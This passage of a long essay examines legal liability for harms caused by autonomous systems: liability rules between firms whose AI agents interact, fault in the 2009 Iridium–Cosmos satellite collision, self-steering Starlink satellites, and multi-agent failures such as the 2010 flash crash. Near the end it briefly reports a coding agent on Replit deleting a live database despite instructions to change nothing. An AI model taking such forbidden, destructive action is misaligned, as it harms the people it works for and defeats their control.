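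Suppose A could prevent the spiral by capping its agent's overnight orders. Using invented figures, the cap would cost $8,000 a year in missed sales, and the chance of a spiral without it is 10% a year. Preventing the spiral would save the two firms an expected $10,000 a year in total, so the cap is worth having. Whether A would adopt it depends on how much of that saving would go to A.

| Rule between A and B | A bears | B bears | A's expected yearly saving from an $8,000 cap |
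|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $60,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Mutual strict liability | $40,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability, with damages paid to the state | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Fault, if B can prove that only A was careless | $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Fault, if nobody can prove carelessness | $60,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 |

A adopts the cap if damages go to the state, or if it expects B to be able to prove that omitting the cap was careless. This gives some economic support to the Convention's fault rule in orbit, since a working fault rule does better than mutual strict liability. But if nobody can prove fault, the operators are in the same position as with no liability.

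C's position is different because strict liability would not swap its loss for another. If one firm's agent alone had caused C's $200,000 loss, that firm would bear all of it and C would owe nothing in return. Shavell makes the same point about accidents in which one side suffers most of the harm, where he thinks ordinary strict liability with a defence for careless victims may give tolerably good incentives. So the economic argument and Fletcher's argument from fairness, which start from opposite views of what tort law is for, both support strict liability to bystanders and cast doubt on it between operators.

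### Unpaid victims and hidden accidents

The obvious objection to paying the state is that victims get nothing, and many people think the main purpose of tort law is to compensate them. Shavell replies that people can insure against their own losses, and that this costs less than litigation. That may be acceptable for two firms that chose to run agents, but it is much less attractive for C, which would have to buy insurance against software it knew nothing about.

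Making A and B pay the state also gives them a reason to stay silent. If both kept quiet about the spiral, A would avoid paying $40,000 and B $60,000. Shavell thinks the state could overcome this problem with autonomous vehicles, because electronic systems will record their movements and the law could require those systems to report accidents. Because of the same problem, he is unsure about extending his rule to other kinds of accident. No comparable system records every purchase order and delivery schedule, so the rule seems a poor fit for agents like A's and B's unless someone builds one.

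Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls the proposal "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He notes that Finsinger and Pauly suggested something similar in 1990, called double liability. He is more interested in whether the theory is sound. If it is, he writes, legal systems have been developing in the wrong direction for over two thousand years, because their basic feature is making one party compensate another. That implication makes the theory's soundness an important question, but it is not a flaw in the reasoning.

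Shavell's model has a more practical weakness. It assumes that travellers know how safe the vehicles on the market are, but firms whose agents meet by chance may know nothing about each other's settings. In the spiral, both agents had to react for the losses to grow, so a limit on either one would have been enough. If damages went to the state and neither firm knew what the other had done, both might pay $8,000 for a limit, spending $16,000 in total to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

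### Making the maker pay when nobody was careless

*Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes a less radical change that keeps compensation for victims. Operators and potential victims would be subject to a negligence rule, and manufacturers to strict liability. A careless operator would pay for the accident, and a careless victim would bear the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer would pay. The paper calls this manufacturer residual liability.

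The rule has four aims: to make people take care, to keep them from using robots too much, to encourage research into safer robots, and to move buyers towards those robots. Operators and victims take care to avoid having to pay. Manufacturers pay for the accidents that still happen, so they gain from preventing them. The price of a robot includes the cost of those accidents, so less safe robots are more expensive, which discourages people from using them too much.

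The proposal mainly covers what the paper calls design limitations, meaning accidents in which a robot meets circumstances its designers did not foresee. A self-driving car may lack the information that a stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street at weekends. Ordinary product liability would not treat the missing information as a defect. Under residual liability, the manufacturer would pay anyway, giving it a reason to build cars that learn about such places and warn each other.

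An interaction between two agents that both work as specified looks much like a design limitation. If A and B had both taken reasonable care, residual liability would let C recover from the agents' developers without having to find a careless party, provided that the law covered purely financial losses. With two developers, a court would have to decide how to divide the damages between them. If A had built its own agent, A would be both operator and manufacturer, and would have to pay even if it had been careful.

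The proposal looks weaker for the losses that A and B cause each other. Suppose neither was careless, and each firm's developer compensated the other firm. The developers would pass the cost on to their customers, so, as under mutual strict liability, A would pay for B's $40,000 loss through the price of its agent and recover its own $60,000 from B's developer. A blended rule would still encourage A and B to take any precautions that a court could find they had neglected, but for the remaining accidents it has the problem that Shavell found with strict liability for makers.

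## Why is fault so hard to establish after a collision in orbit?

If no one can prove fault, a fault rule doesn't encourage satellite operators to take care. The best test so far is the collision on 10 February 2009 between Iridium 33, a working American satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. It was the first known collision between two satellites in orbit. No court or commission heard the case, but lawyers have argued both sides of it since.

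### The collision over Siberia

Iridium 33 was one of 66 satellites in a phone network run by Iridium, a private company. Russia launched Cosmos 2251, a military communications satellite, in June 1993, and it stopped working about two years later. The two satellites collided almost at right angles at 16:56 UTC, about 785 km above northern Siberia. Weeden's *Billiards in space* puts their combined speed at around 10 km per second. Iridium lost contact with its satellite and asked the US military for help, and military radars confirmed that two objects had broken up.

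By September 2010 the US tracking network had catalogued 1,875 fragments larger than 10 cm, 528 from Iridium 33 and 1,347 from Cosmos 2251, according to the Secure World Foundation. *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* (Kelso, 2009) estimated that more than half of the Iridium fragments catalogued by then would still be in orbit a century later. The debris therefore still endangers satellites whose operators had nothing to do with the collision.

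### The case against Russia

Russia left a 900 kg satellite in an orbit that other operators used, and had no way to steer it. Some commentators argue that Russia accepted the risk of an eventual collision by letting the satellite run out of control.

It is hard to identify a duty that Russia broke. Von der Dunk (2010), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, notes that in 1993 and 1995 no rule required a State to remove a failing satellite from its orbit. The closest rule was Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which he reads as a duty to try in good faith to avoid harmful contamination of space. It is also unclear whether Cosmos 2251 failed suddenly or slowly enough for its operators to act.

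Guidelines on debris came later, from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), a forum of national space agencies, in 2002 and from the UN's space committee in 2007. Russia would not have breached even the IADC guidelines. They allowed a satellite to stay in low orbit for up to 25 years after its mission ended, so one that stopped working in 1995 could have stayed until 2020, eleven years after the collision.

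Russia might instead have been at fault for failing to give a warning. Article IX also requires States to act with "due regard" for each other's interests. Aoki, in *The Standard of Due Diligence in Operating a Space Object*, argues that this duty would have obliged Russia to alert the United States if Russia had known enough about where Cosmos 2251 was heading. The Russian authorities denied knowing of any danger, and Aoki found no established evidence that they knew.

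### The case against Iridium

Only Iridium's satellite could have moved out of the way. Von der Dunk reasons that fault implies a choice between courses of action, and Russia had been unable to move its satellite for more than thirteen years. By a dictionary definition, Iridium would therefore be at fault. He finds this counter-intuitive, because the owner of a healthy satellite in its proper orbit would have to pay for wrecking a piece of junk.

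An Iridium spokesperson confirmed that the company could have moved the satellite if it had received a warning. A public service called SOCRATES predicted a close approach in all 14 of its reports during the week before the collision. The last report, issued less than two hours beforehand, predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres.

However, that approach ranked only 152nd on the service's list for all satellites. The predicted distance had been 117 metres on 6 February and 1.2 km a day later. Iridium's fleet had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within 5 km every week. Kelso concludes that nobody could have picked out the dangerous one from the public data.

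Better data existed, according to Weeden, a former US Air Force orbital analyst. The military kept two catalogues. The public one averaged out the forces on a satellite along its orbit, which made it accurate enough for finding the satellite again but not for predicting collisions. The other was much more precise and included an estimate of the error in each position. The military used it to screen a limited list of satellites, starting with crewed spacecraft and critical military and intelligence satellites. The list was limited mainly because there were too few trained analysts.

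Iridium could ask the Air Force for precise information about particular approaches, but Mejia-Kaiser, in *Collision Course*, could not establish how far it had done so. When it applied for a licence, the company had also promised its US regulator that it would consider monitoring for possible collisions if a suitable service was available, and that it would manoeuvre to reduce the risk.

Aoki thinks Iridium could have been negligent if reliable data was available, the collision was foreseeable and it was reasonable to expect the company to move the satellite. She finds the first two conditions unproved and doubts the third, partly because a manoeuvre might have ended the ageing satellite's working life.

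The US government could have been at fault even if Iridium was not. After the collision, the Air Force began sending precise warnings to more operators, who made nearly 50 avoidance manoeuvres by March 2010. This suggests the Air Force could have warned Iridium too. Whether it was careless not to do so depends on military capabilities that remain largely secret, and Aoki doubts that anyone will ever raise the question.

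Neither the case against Russia nor the one against Iridium is strong. Russia had no applicable duty at the time, and there is no proof that Iridium knew, or should have known, which of its many warnings mattered.

### Why neither State claimed

Neither the United States nor Russia presented a claim within the one-year limit. Russia had little reason to seek compensation for a useless satellite, and Iridium announced that it had a spare ready. Von der Dunk describes both sides as trying to calm the dispute.

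It was also doubtful whether the Convention applied at all. Iridium itself had bought the launch, on a Russian rocket from a Russian-run spaceport in Kazakhstan. The definition of a launching State covers a State that procures a launch, but doesn't mention a company that does so. The United States never registered Iridium 33 with the UN either. On a literal reading, Russia and Kazakhstan were therefore the launching States of Iridium 33.

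That would make Russia a launching State of both satellites, but Article III covers damage that one launching State's object causes to another launching State's object. Some scholars avoid this result by treating the United States as a launching State because Iridium was an American company. Von der Dunk considers that reading hard to reconcile with the text.

### What "fault" means

Aoki reports that the negotiators deliberately left fault undefined because they feared that arguing about a definition would delay the Convention. Lawyers have since proposed different meanings. The Space Review's *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)* treats fault as an intentional act or omission. Aoki, drawing on a comparison of several countries' laws, treats it as a failure to meet the standard of care, as in negligence. The US government took the same view as Aoki when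 the Senate considered the Convention.

Suppose an operator forgets to check its collision warnings for a week and its satellite destroys another. On Aoki's reading, the operator is at fault because it was careless, whereas the narrower reading might require the claimant to show that the operator chose not to check. Aoki's reading seems better because it matches the meaning of "fault" in most of the legal systems she discusses, but it doesn't specify what a reasonable operator would do.

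The Convention provides no test of causation either, although Article III requires the damage to be "due to" fault. Suppose Russia had been careless in 1995. A tribunal could hold that this caused the collision, because the satellite would otherwise have been gone. It could instead hold that the carelessness was too remote a cause, because fourteen years had passed and Iridium had a chance to move its own satellite.

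The space treaties also do not specify how strong the proof of fault must be. Hertzfeld, in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, asks whether a claimant must show that fault was more likely than not, or meet the stricter test of clear and convincing evidence.

### When is it reasonable not to move?

Avoiding a collision may interrupt a satellite's service, and it uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's life. Operators therefore ignore most warnings. Weeden reports that the French space agency screened 15 satellites in 2008 and received 881 alerts. Of these, 344 turned out to involve a collision risk above 1 in 10,000, and 13 a risk above 1 in 1,000. Only two exceeded 1 in 100, the level that required a manoeuvre.

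Mejia-Kaiser cites an estimate from US Air Force data that the chance of the Iridium–Cosmos collision was 1 in 10,000. A specialist at the French agency said that a warning at that level called for more detailed analysis before any decision to act. The agency moved its own satellites when the risk reached 1 in 100. The collision itself does not show that staying put was careless, because operators who accept many small risks will occasionally have a collision.

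Whether an operator acted reasonably also depends on whose losses a tribunal counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a satellite is worth $50 million and moving it would cost $20,000. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000, the operator's expected loss is $5,000, which is less than the cost of moving. If the debris would also cost other operators $450 million over the following century, the total expected loss is $50,000, and the operator should move the satellite. The Convention does not specify which calculation a careful operator should make.

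### Guidelines that are not binding

The UN's 2007 debris guidelines are an obvious source for a standard of care. They recommend designing spacecraft that release no debris in normal use and removing them from low orbits when their missions end. The UN General Assembly endorsed the guidelines, but they are not legally binding. Some are also undemanding. For example, if orbital data indicate a potential collision, an avoidance manoeuvre "should be considered", so an operator complies even if it considers moving and decides against it.

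In 2015 a State asked the UN space committee's legal subcommittee whether failing to follow such guidelines could amount to fault under the Convention. The Space Review article says it does not automatically. A State that deliberately releases debris that destroys a satellite is at fault because the act was intentional, whether or not it broke a guideline. But if its satellite breaks down and cannot avoid others, the State is not at fault, because it did not choose the failure. The article gives guidelines a smaller role, as evidence that the damage was foreseeable.

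Aoki would give non-binding guidelines more weight. Under Article III, a State with excellent licensing laws still has to pay if a company it is responsible for was careless. She infers that a State can be liable for fault without having broken international law. If so, the standard of care need not come only from binding rules. Guidelines could also help set it by describing the practice that a skilled profession expects of its members, similar to the standard of good seamanship for sailors.

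The more persuasive view is that breaking a guideline is relevant to fault, but a tribunal would still have to decide whether the operator had a good reason for breaking it. This view is more persuasive because courts already judge doctors in much the same way.

### Whose fragment was it?

It was soon clear which satellites were involved in the 2009 collision, but an operator whose satellite is struck by smaller debris may never find out what hit it. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, report that surveillance networks track around 47,280 objects, of which about 15,800 are working satellites. A year earlier, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported about 40,000 tracked objects and about 11,000 working satellites.

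Most debris is too small to track. Chen and colleagues cite model estimates of about 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm and 1.5 million between 1 and 10 cm. Tracked objects make up only about 3% of those larger than 1 cm, a size big enough to cause catastrophic damage. If an untracked fragment disables a satellite, its owner may struggle to show that a collision happened, let alone whose debris caused it.

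Better sensors solve only part of the problem. ESA (2026) reports that observers can now detect more objects, but cannot link many of them to a source or a particular break-up. A claimant might know the size and path of the fragment that struck its satellite, but not which State to claim against.

In 2009 Mejia-Kaiser wrote that tracing damage to the operator of the original object no longer appeared to be a problem. That may be true of large, catalogued objects, but not of most debris. Chen and colleagues call fault-based liability in space "nearly inoperative" because attribution is so poor. They are right that it barely works, but better tracking alone would not fix it, because fault was still unclear after the 2009 satellite collision, when attribution was easy.

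It is also legally unclear whether a very small fragment counts as one of a space object's "component parts". Hertzfeld thinks diplomats would probably count a chip of paint from a satellite, but a court might not. If a court did not, the Convention would offer no compensation for damage the chip caused.

Sometimes the law makes attribution easier. If a fragment from the 2009 collision destroyed a French satellite tomorrow, France would not need to show whether it came from Iridium 33 or Cosmos 2251. Von der Dunk explains that under Article IV, the claim would depend on who was at fault in the original collision. Nobody established that at the time, and France would have to prove it with evidence that is now almost 18 years old.

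### Who holds the evidence

Investigators cannot visit the site of a collision in orbit, so they depend on tracking data and operators' records. Militaries and companies hold much of this and have reasons to keep it secret. After the 2009 collision, Kelso could reconstruct the public predictions from start to finish. There is no comparable public account of what the US military's precise catalogue showed beforehand, or of how Iridium's staff handled the warnings they received.

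International law offers some help with proving fault. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 concerned damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a victim may rely more freely on indirect evidence when one State has exclusive control over the place where the harm occurred. Mejia-Kaiser suggests applying this reasoning to collisions in orbit. A tribunal might, for example, draw conclusions from a State's refusal to release its satellite's records.

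The Court gave indirect evidence special weight when a series of facts led "logically to a single conclusion". The known facts about Iridium 33 do not lead to a single conclusion, because they are consistent both with a company that ignored a useful warning and with one that had no means of recognising it.

A claimant would also need somewhere to bring its evidence. There is no record of States ever setting up a Claims Commission, and such a commission can usually only make a recommendation. As a result, no decisions have filled the gaps in Article III the way courts have worked out what careful driving means. Hertzfeld put the chance of recovering damages in court at "almost zero" for a satellite owner whose property is hit by debris from someone else's collision.

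### Is a standard of care emerging?

Some lawyers expect practice to supply the standard of care that the treaty lacks. Mejia-Kaiser divided care into awareness of a danger and the ability to take reasonable action against it. After the 2009 collision, the US military began offering commercial operators more precise data and daily collision screening. She argued that operators might soon have a duty to stay informed, and that a tribunal could treat them as aware of any warning available to them.

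In *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, Gabriele Redigonda suggests that guidelines could become the customary standard of care, and that tracking data could be evidence of whether operators had complied. But a practice becomes binding custom only if States generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it.

National licensing rules have gone further than international law. Since September 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission has required satellites it licenses in low orbit to complete disposal within five years of the end of their missions if they will re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled. Under the same limit, Cosmos 2251 would have had to complete disposal by 2000, nine years before the collision.

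A claimant could use such a rule as the standard for judging an American operator that abandoned a working satellite. The rule would be less useful if the satellite had failed without warning. Chen and colleagues point out that operators can also avoid the rule by getting a licence elsewhere. Aoki expects national courts to give licence conditions more weight than diplomats would in negotiations under the Convention.

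Some national laws do less to define care. The British and French rules that Chen and colleagues describe and the Estonian bill that Teige reports deal largely with insurance and with how operators and their governments share the cost of claims. They may make an operator more cautious, but a foreign State cannot learn from them what the operator should have done.

ESA's full report for 2026 still describes the IADC guidelines as a baseline for non-binding policies, national laws and technical standards. Nations, operators and manufacturers decide whether to implement the guidelines. Compliance is improving, but ESA considers it too slow and inconsistent. The target for clearing low orbits is also moving from 25 years to five. This change shows that expectations are rising, but it makes it hard to argue that States have already agreed on a binding limit.

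By 2026 the standard of care had therefore become firmer for disposing of satellites than for avoiding collisions. If an operator abandoned a working satellite in a busy orbit today, its State could no longer argue, as Russia could in 2009, that no relevant standard existed. An operator in Iridium's position would find it harder to plead ignorance, because better warnings are available. But it could still argue that the risk was too small to justify moving, since no treaty sets the collision probability at which a satellite must move. There is also no general treaty rule on which of two working satellites must give way when both can move.

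## Who is at fault when satellites steer themselves?

Unlike Cosmos 2251, many of the objects that satellites now have to avoid can also move. SpaceX runs more than 11,000 Starlink satellites, which provide internet access and can change course without human instruction. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026. Orbit therefore already contains autonomous systems that belong to different parties and react to each other.

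### How automated collision avoidance works

The process starts with radars and telescopes, which track where objects are. Operators can add their satellites' planned paths, including manoeuvres that no radar could predict. Each path comes with an estimate of its likely error. Software projects the paths forward and looks for objects that will pass close to each other. Chen and colleagues warn that if the error estimates are out of date or too optimistic, objects that were expected to miss each other can collide.

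The software then calculates the probability of a collision from the predicted distance and the likely errors. If the probability is above a set threshold, the satellite fires its thrusters. A short burn changes the satellite's height most on the side of the orbit opposite the burn, so a good time to fire is half an orbit before the approach.

Finally, the operator should publish the new path so that others can repeat the calculation. The US military screens satellites' paths every eight hours, according to a July report from SpaceX (2026) to the Federal Communications Commission. If a satellite moves shortly before an approach, other operators may still be using its old path.

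This can make two sensible manoeuvres dangerous. Suppose a Japanese satellite is about to pass 100 metres below a Brazilian one, which both operators' software treats as too close. The Japanese satellite climbs 400 metres to pass 300 metres above the other. The Brazilian satellite climbs 300 metres to widen the original gap to 400 metres. Leaving aside small changes in timing, both end up at the same height and collide. Either manoeuvre alone would have been safe, and so would doing nothing. Like the restocking spiral, this is an interaction harm between systems that worked as specified.

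### How often satellites move

SpaceX reported that its satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025. They made 207,152 in the next six months, about one every 76 seconds.

The increase does not prove that orbit became more dangerous. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* gives the same caution about an earlier rise, because SpaceX had lowered its threshold for moving satellites. Starlink satellites now move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX describes the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times as high.

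A claimant could cite SpaceX's threshold as evidence that an operator is careless if it waits for a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 before moving a satellite. The operator would reply that it followed the industry standard. That is a good defence for the owner of one satellite but a weaker one for the owner of thousands, because an operator that ignores 10,000 approaches, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, should expect about one collision.

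Unannounced manoeuvres are a more direct sign of trouble. WFTV reports that SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre over six months. Only about half the operators of the other manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths. Some shared data is also poor. SpaceX has received predicted paths that showed satellites in stable circular orbits re-entering the atmosphere.

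SpaceX has an interest in this account because it wants regulators to impose on competitors the same reporting duties it has. It complains in particular that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share flight paths or contact details. Bela reports in the South China Morning Post that the Chinese side has also complained about the safety of rival satellite networks.

### Aeolus and Starlink

In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, out of the way of a Starlink satellite. According to ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019), this was the first time the agency had moved a satellite to avoid one in a large constellation, and it expected close approaches between two working spacecraft to become more frequent.

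The two operators had several days to agree on whose satellite should move. The European External Action Service's *SOS SOS SOS* reports that ESA's team contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, as the estimated risk was rising. SpaceX did not plan to act. By Thursday evening the risk had passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. ESA decided on Sunday to move Aeolus and on Monday morning fired the satellite's thrusters three times, half an orbit before the possible collision.

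SpaceX blamed an internal email problem for its failure to coordinate, according to Seradata's *ESA moves its Aeolus spacecraft in “game of chicken”* (2019). If the satellites had collided, ESA could have argued that SpaceX was careless about reading its messages. SpaceX could have replied that ESA knew the risk and could have moved. A tribunal would have had to weigh these arguments without a rule giving either satellite the right of way. The alleged carelessness would have been an ordinary human failing, even though one of the satellites belonged to a fleet designed to steer itself.

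### A right-of-way agreement

In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX announced an agreement on which of their satellites should move to avoid a collision. Starlink satellites manoeuvre, automatically or on command, and NASA's satellites stay on course. Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* (2021) explains that this keeps the two satellites from accidentally moving into each other.

The agreement's central clause, quoted in SlashGear's *SpaceX Agrees To Shift Starlink Satellites If NASA Collision Looms*, is that "NASA will maintain its planned trajectory unless otherwise informed by SpaceX". Under the agreement, a launch problem or a fault in a Starlink satellite's guidance or propulsion may require an exception. The agreement also commits NASA to making "reasonable efforts" to give the US military accurate flight paths and error estimates, so that the military can check them against Starlink's.

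A rule like this makes fault easier to decide. If the Brazilian satellite in the example had the right of way, the Japanese one would climb alone and pass 300 metres above it. If the Brazilian satellite climbed as well, its operator would have broken the rule, and a tribunal would not need to decide whether climbing was sensible. But if a Starlink satellite hit a NASA satellite because NASA had supplied a poor flight path, the parties could still dispute whether NASA's efforts had been reasonable.

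The agreement binds only NASA and SpaceX. Both are American, so a collision between their satellites would normally fall outside Article III, which covers damage to another State's space object. Chatzipanagiotis (2020) argues in *Whose Fault Is It?* that special agreements between States about a joint space project cannot bind other States but may still indicate what conduct is reasonable. A tribunal might give the NASA agreement similar weight, even though one party is a company.

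That argument would be stronger if SpaceX used the same rule with everyone. When another operator's satellite crosses an orbit that Starlink uses, SpaceX typically agrees that the other satellite will move if there is plenty of time, and that Starlink will move if a risk remains shortly before the two pass each other. Starlink can then still avoid a collision if the first manoeuvre fails. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. Starlink usually gives way, but this habit does not oblige other operators to stay on course.

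### Can a machine's choice be a fault?

Chatzipanagiotis reads "persons for whom it is responsible" in Article III to mean people and organisations. The phrase still applies when a satellite chooses its own course, because someone owns and operates the satellite and a State is responsible for that operator. This might change only if a national law made an AI system a legal person.

On this view, a tribunal should examine what people did before the satellite moved. They may have trained the software on too little data, tested it badly, failed to install an update or left no way for a person to intervene. In the example, a claimant could ask whether the Japanese operator had ever tested its software against a satellite that was also trying to avoid a collision.

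This approach is harder to apply if everyone was careful and the software still made a bad choice. The legal scholar G. A. Long, whom Chatzipanagiotis cites, thinks that an intelligent space object's decision would not count as the fault of a person for whom the State is responsible. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, similarly suggests that the fault might lie in the programming, testing or deployment of the software and not in the State's behaviour. But people program, test and deploy the software, so the question is still whether the State is responsible for those people.

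Chatzipanagiotis proposes, as a minimum standard, that there would be fault in these cases if a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided the damage. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that fault concerns people's behaviour, since the test measures the machine's performance. But the standard would help victims, because they would not have to find the careless programmer.

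He recognises that a human standard is too low for systems that outperform people and meaningless for tasks people cannot do. Starlink's collision avoidance may be such a task, because a human team could hardly examine a new manoeuvre every 76 seconds. The standard would work better for a single satellite whose operator has days to consider a warning, as ESA did with Aeolus.

Claimants may also fail to prove causation. Chatzipanagiotis thinks that damage caused by software that learns will often not count as foreseeable, because the operator may be unable to predict what the software will do. That seems too pessimistic for collision avoidance. An operator can foresee that a bad manoeuvre might cause a collision, even if it can't foresee the particular manoeuvre. Much depends on how precisely a tribunal expects the operator to have foreseen events.

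### When the software comes from another country

An operator in one State may control a satellite using software that a company in a second State wrote and updates, and that runs on servers in a third. The International Institute of Space Law's working group could not agree on which of these States must authorise and supervise the activity under the Outer Space Treaty. One member thought it could be the developer's State, because probably only that State can supervise the maintenance and updates. Others chose the State that deploys and controls the satellite.

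If a careful operator installs a faulty update from a foreign developer and the operator's satellite then hits another, the launching State could argue that it is not responsible for the developer. If the developer's State had no part in the launch, it is not a launching State and owes nothing under the Liability Convention. The victim could be left with a claim against the developer in a national court.

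Making the deploying State responsible is more practical, because that State can refuse to license a satellite until the operator has tested the software. But this closes the gap in responsibility only if a tribunal treats the developer's mistake as the operator's own or finds that the operator should have caught it.

### Two sets of proposals

*Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) proposes closing the gap by amending the Convention so that the term "launching State" includes any State or private company that procures or controls a satellite's AI system. A victim could then claim directly against a company that controlled the faulty software.

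Li would also write standards of care for AI systems into the fault rule. The standards would cover technical safety and ethics, and would classify systems by how far a person can control or override them, with stricter requirements for systems that allow less control. After a collision, a tribunal would ask whether the system's design, programming or operation had departed from the standards, and how well the system had handled unexpected conditions.

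These standards would give a tribunal a firmer basis for judging fault than the Convention, which does not define the term, but they would not settle every collision between two autonomous satellites. The Japanese and Brazilian systems could each pass a safety test against debris, which does not react, and then climb into each other. A useful standard would have to include tests against other manoeuvring satellites, or a rule on which satellite moves.

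Li's proposal for damage on the ground is less convincing. He would keep absolute liability only where nobody had properly certified the AI system. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove fault. He argues that launching States have less control over autonomous systems than over earlier spacecraft, and that victims can now find more information about accidents. He accepts that the present rule should stay until certification standards exist.

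A State that allows an autonomous satellite to fly has still chosen to create a risk, and villagers hit by the wreckage had no part in that choice. Li's change would require them to prove fault, which is the hardest part of a claim for damage in orbit. Public information about the satellite may not reveal why its software steered it towards their village.

The working group of the International Institute of Space Law would keep the definition of a launching State. It argues that victims can nearly always find at least one State to claim against, usually the one that registered the satellite. This is probably overstated, since the United States never registered Iridium 33 with the UN.

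Its recommendations rely more on contracts, technical standards and traffic rules. Operators would bear the risks of a mission, while developers would be responsible for defects in design or updates. Satellites would log their decisions, and standard procedures for sharing data and avoiding collisions would draw on those for aircraft and ships. Eventually an international authority could manage space traffic. These measures address the collision between the Japanese and Brazilian satellites more directly than Li's standards do, because they concern how systems interact.

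The group takes the opposite direction from Li on liability, suggesting that operators could face strict liability modeled on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, with lower payments where the victim was negligent. Compulsory insurance and an international fund would support the payments. Claimants would not have to find a careless programmer, but between two operators the scheme would have the weakness that Shavell identified in mutual strict liability.

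The group also wants liability to pass to the buyer when an operator sells a satellite in orbit, because the buyer then controls it. Under the current treaties, a sale contract could require the buyer to reimburse the original launching State, but a foreign victim could still claim against that State.

### The case for leaving the treaty alone

Chatzipanagiotis argues that the Convention already covers AI because software is a component of a space object. The launching State remains liable for damage on the ground whether or not a person chose the satellite's course. He also argues that abolishing the fault rule for damage in orbit would solve nothing, because absolute liability exists to protect those who take no part in space activities.

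He also considers an amendment unrealistic because States are extremely reluctant even to discuss binding rules. He would instead develop non-binding traffic rules and technical standards that set the required performance and let operators decide how to achieve it. States working together could add their own agreements. Insurance on an operator's own satellite, along with national law, would cover some losses for which nobody could prove fault.

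This is the stronger case for collisions in orbit, because most of what the law lacks there is detail that can be read into the word "fault". A tribunal could use a traffic rule to decide whether an operator had been careless without any change to Article III. The approach does less for the victim of a foreign developer's mistake, since a technical standard cannot make a State responsible for a company outside its control. It also depends on operators taking part. If the Brazilian operator does not publish its satellite's path, a rule requiring the Japanese satellite to give way does not establish which way it should move.

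## How do AI agents cause harm together, and which harms resemble a collision in orbit?

When two satellites dodge into each other, the harm is easy to picture. Harm from interactions between software agents can be less visible. Agents may escalate each other's behavior, spread one system's failure to others, garble a task when handing it over, or cooperate in ways nobody ordered. Testing each agent separately cannot rule out these harms because, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues, agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe system.

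Evidence of failures between agents in real use remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates those that harmed someone from demonstrations of what an agent could do. A single agent can cause harm on its own. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Some of the best evidence on interactions comes from financial markets, where simpler programs have traded with each other for years.

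### A feedback loop: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. Staff from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. They published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

They traced the crash to one large sale. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager, which tried to sell 75,000 futures contracts in 20 minutes. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The firm used a simple algorithm that sold more when trading was busier.

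High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the contracts. When their programs had accumulated too many, they began to sell aggressively, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post on the findings, adds that the traders' programs also passed contracts back and forth. Contracts changed hands 27,000 times in 14 seconds, for a net change of only about 200.

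Suppose, with invented figures, the fund's algorithm sells one contract for every ten that others trade. If others trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, it sells 1,000. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves until that volume reaches 30,000, it sells 3,000, even though nobody wants to own more contracts. The algorithm treats high volume as a sign of demand, and its own sales help keep volume high.

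The price of the futures fell by about 3% in three minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% of their value before rebounding.

An investor who sold at the bottom could argue that the fund was careless to let trading volume drive such a large sale. The fund could reply that selling contracts is lawful and that other firms' programs turned its sale into a crash. Causation would also be hard to prove. Euromoney reports that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the industry, even after an investigation of almost five months.

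CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new circuit breakers, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. A circuit breaker can interrupt a loop no matter who started it, so this response did not depend on settling who was at fault. Nothing similar would have stopped the spiral between A, the wholesaler, and B, the haulier, because they did not trade through an exchange that could halt both agents.

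### A cascade: Quoine v B2C2

A feedback loop returns effects to the system that produced them, while a cascade spreads a failure from one system to the next. The dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) began when a failure cascaded through several trading programs.

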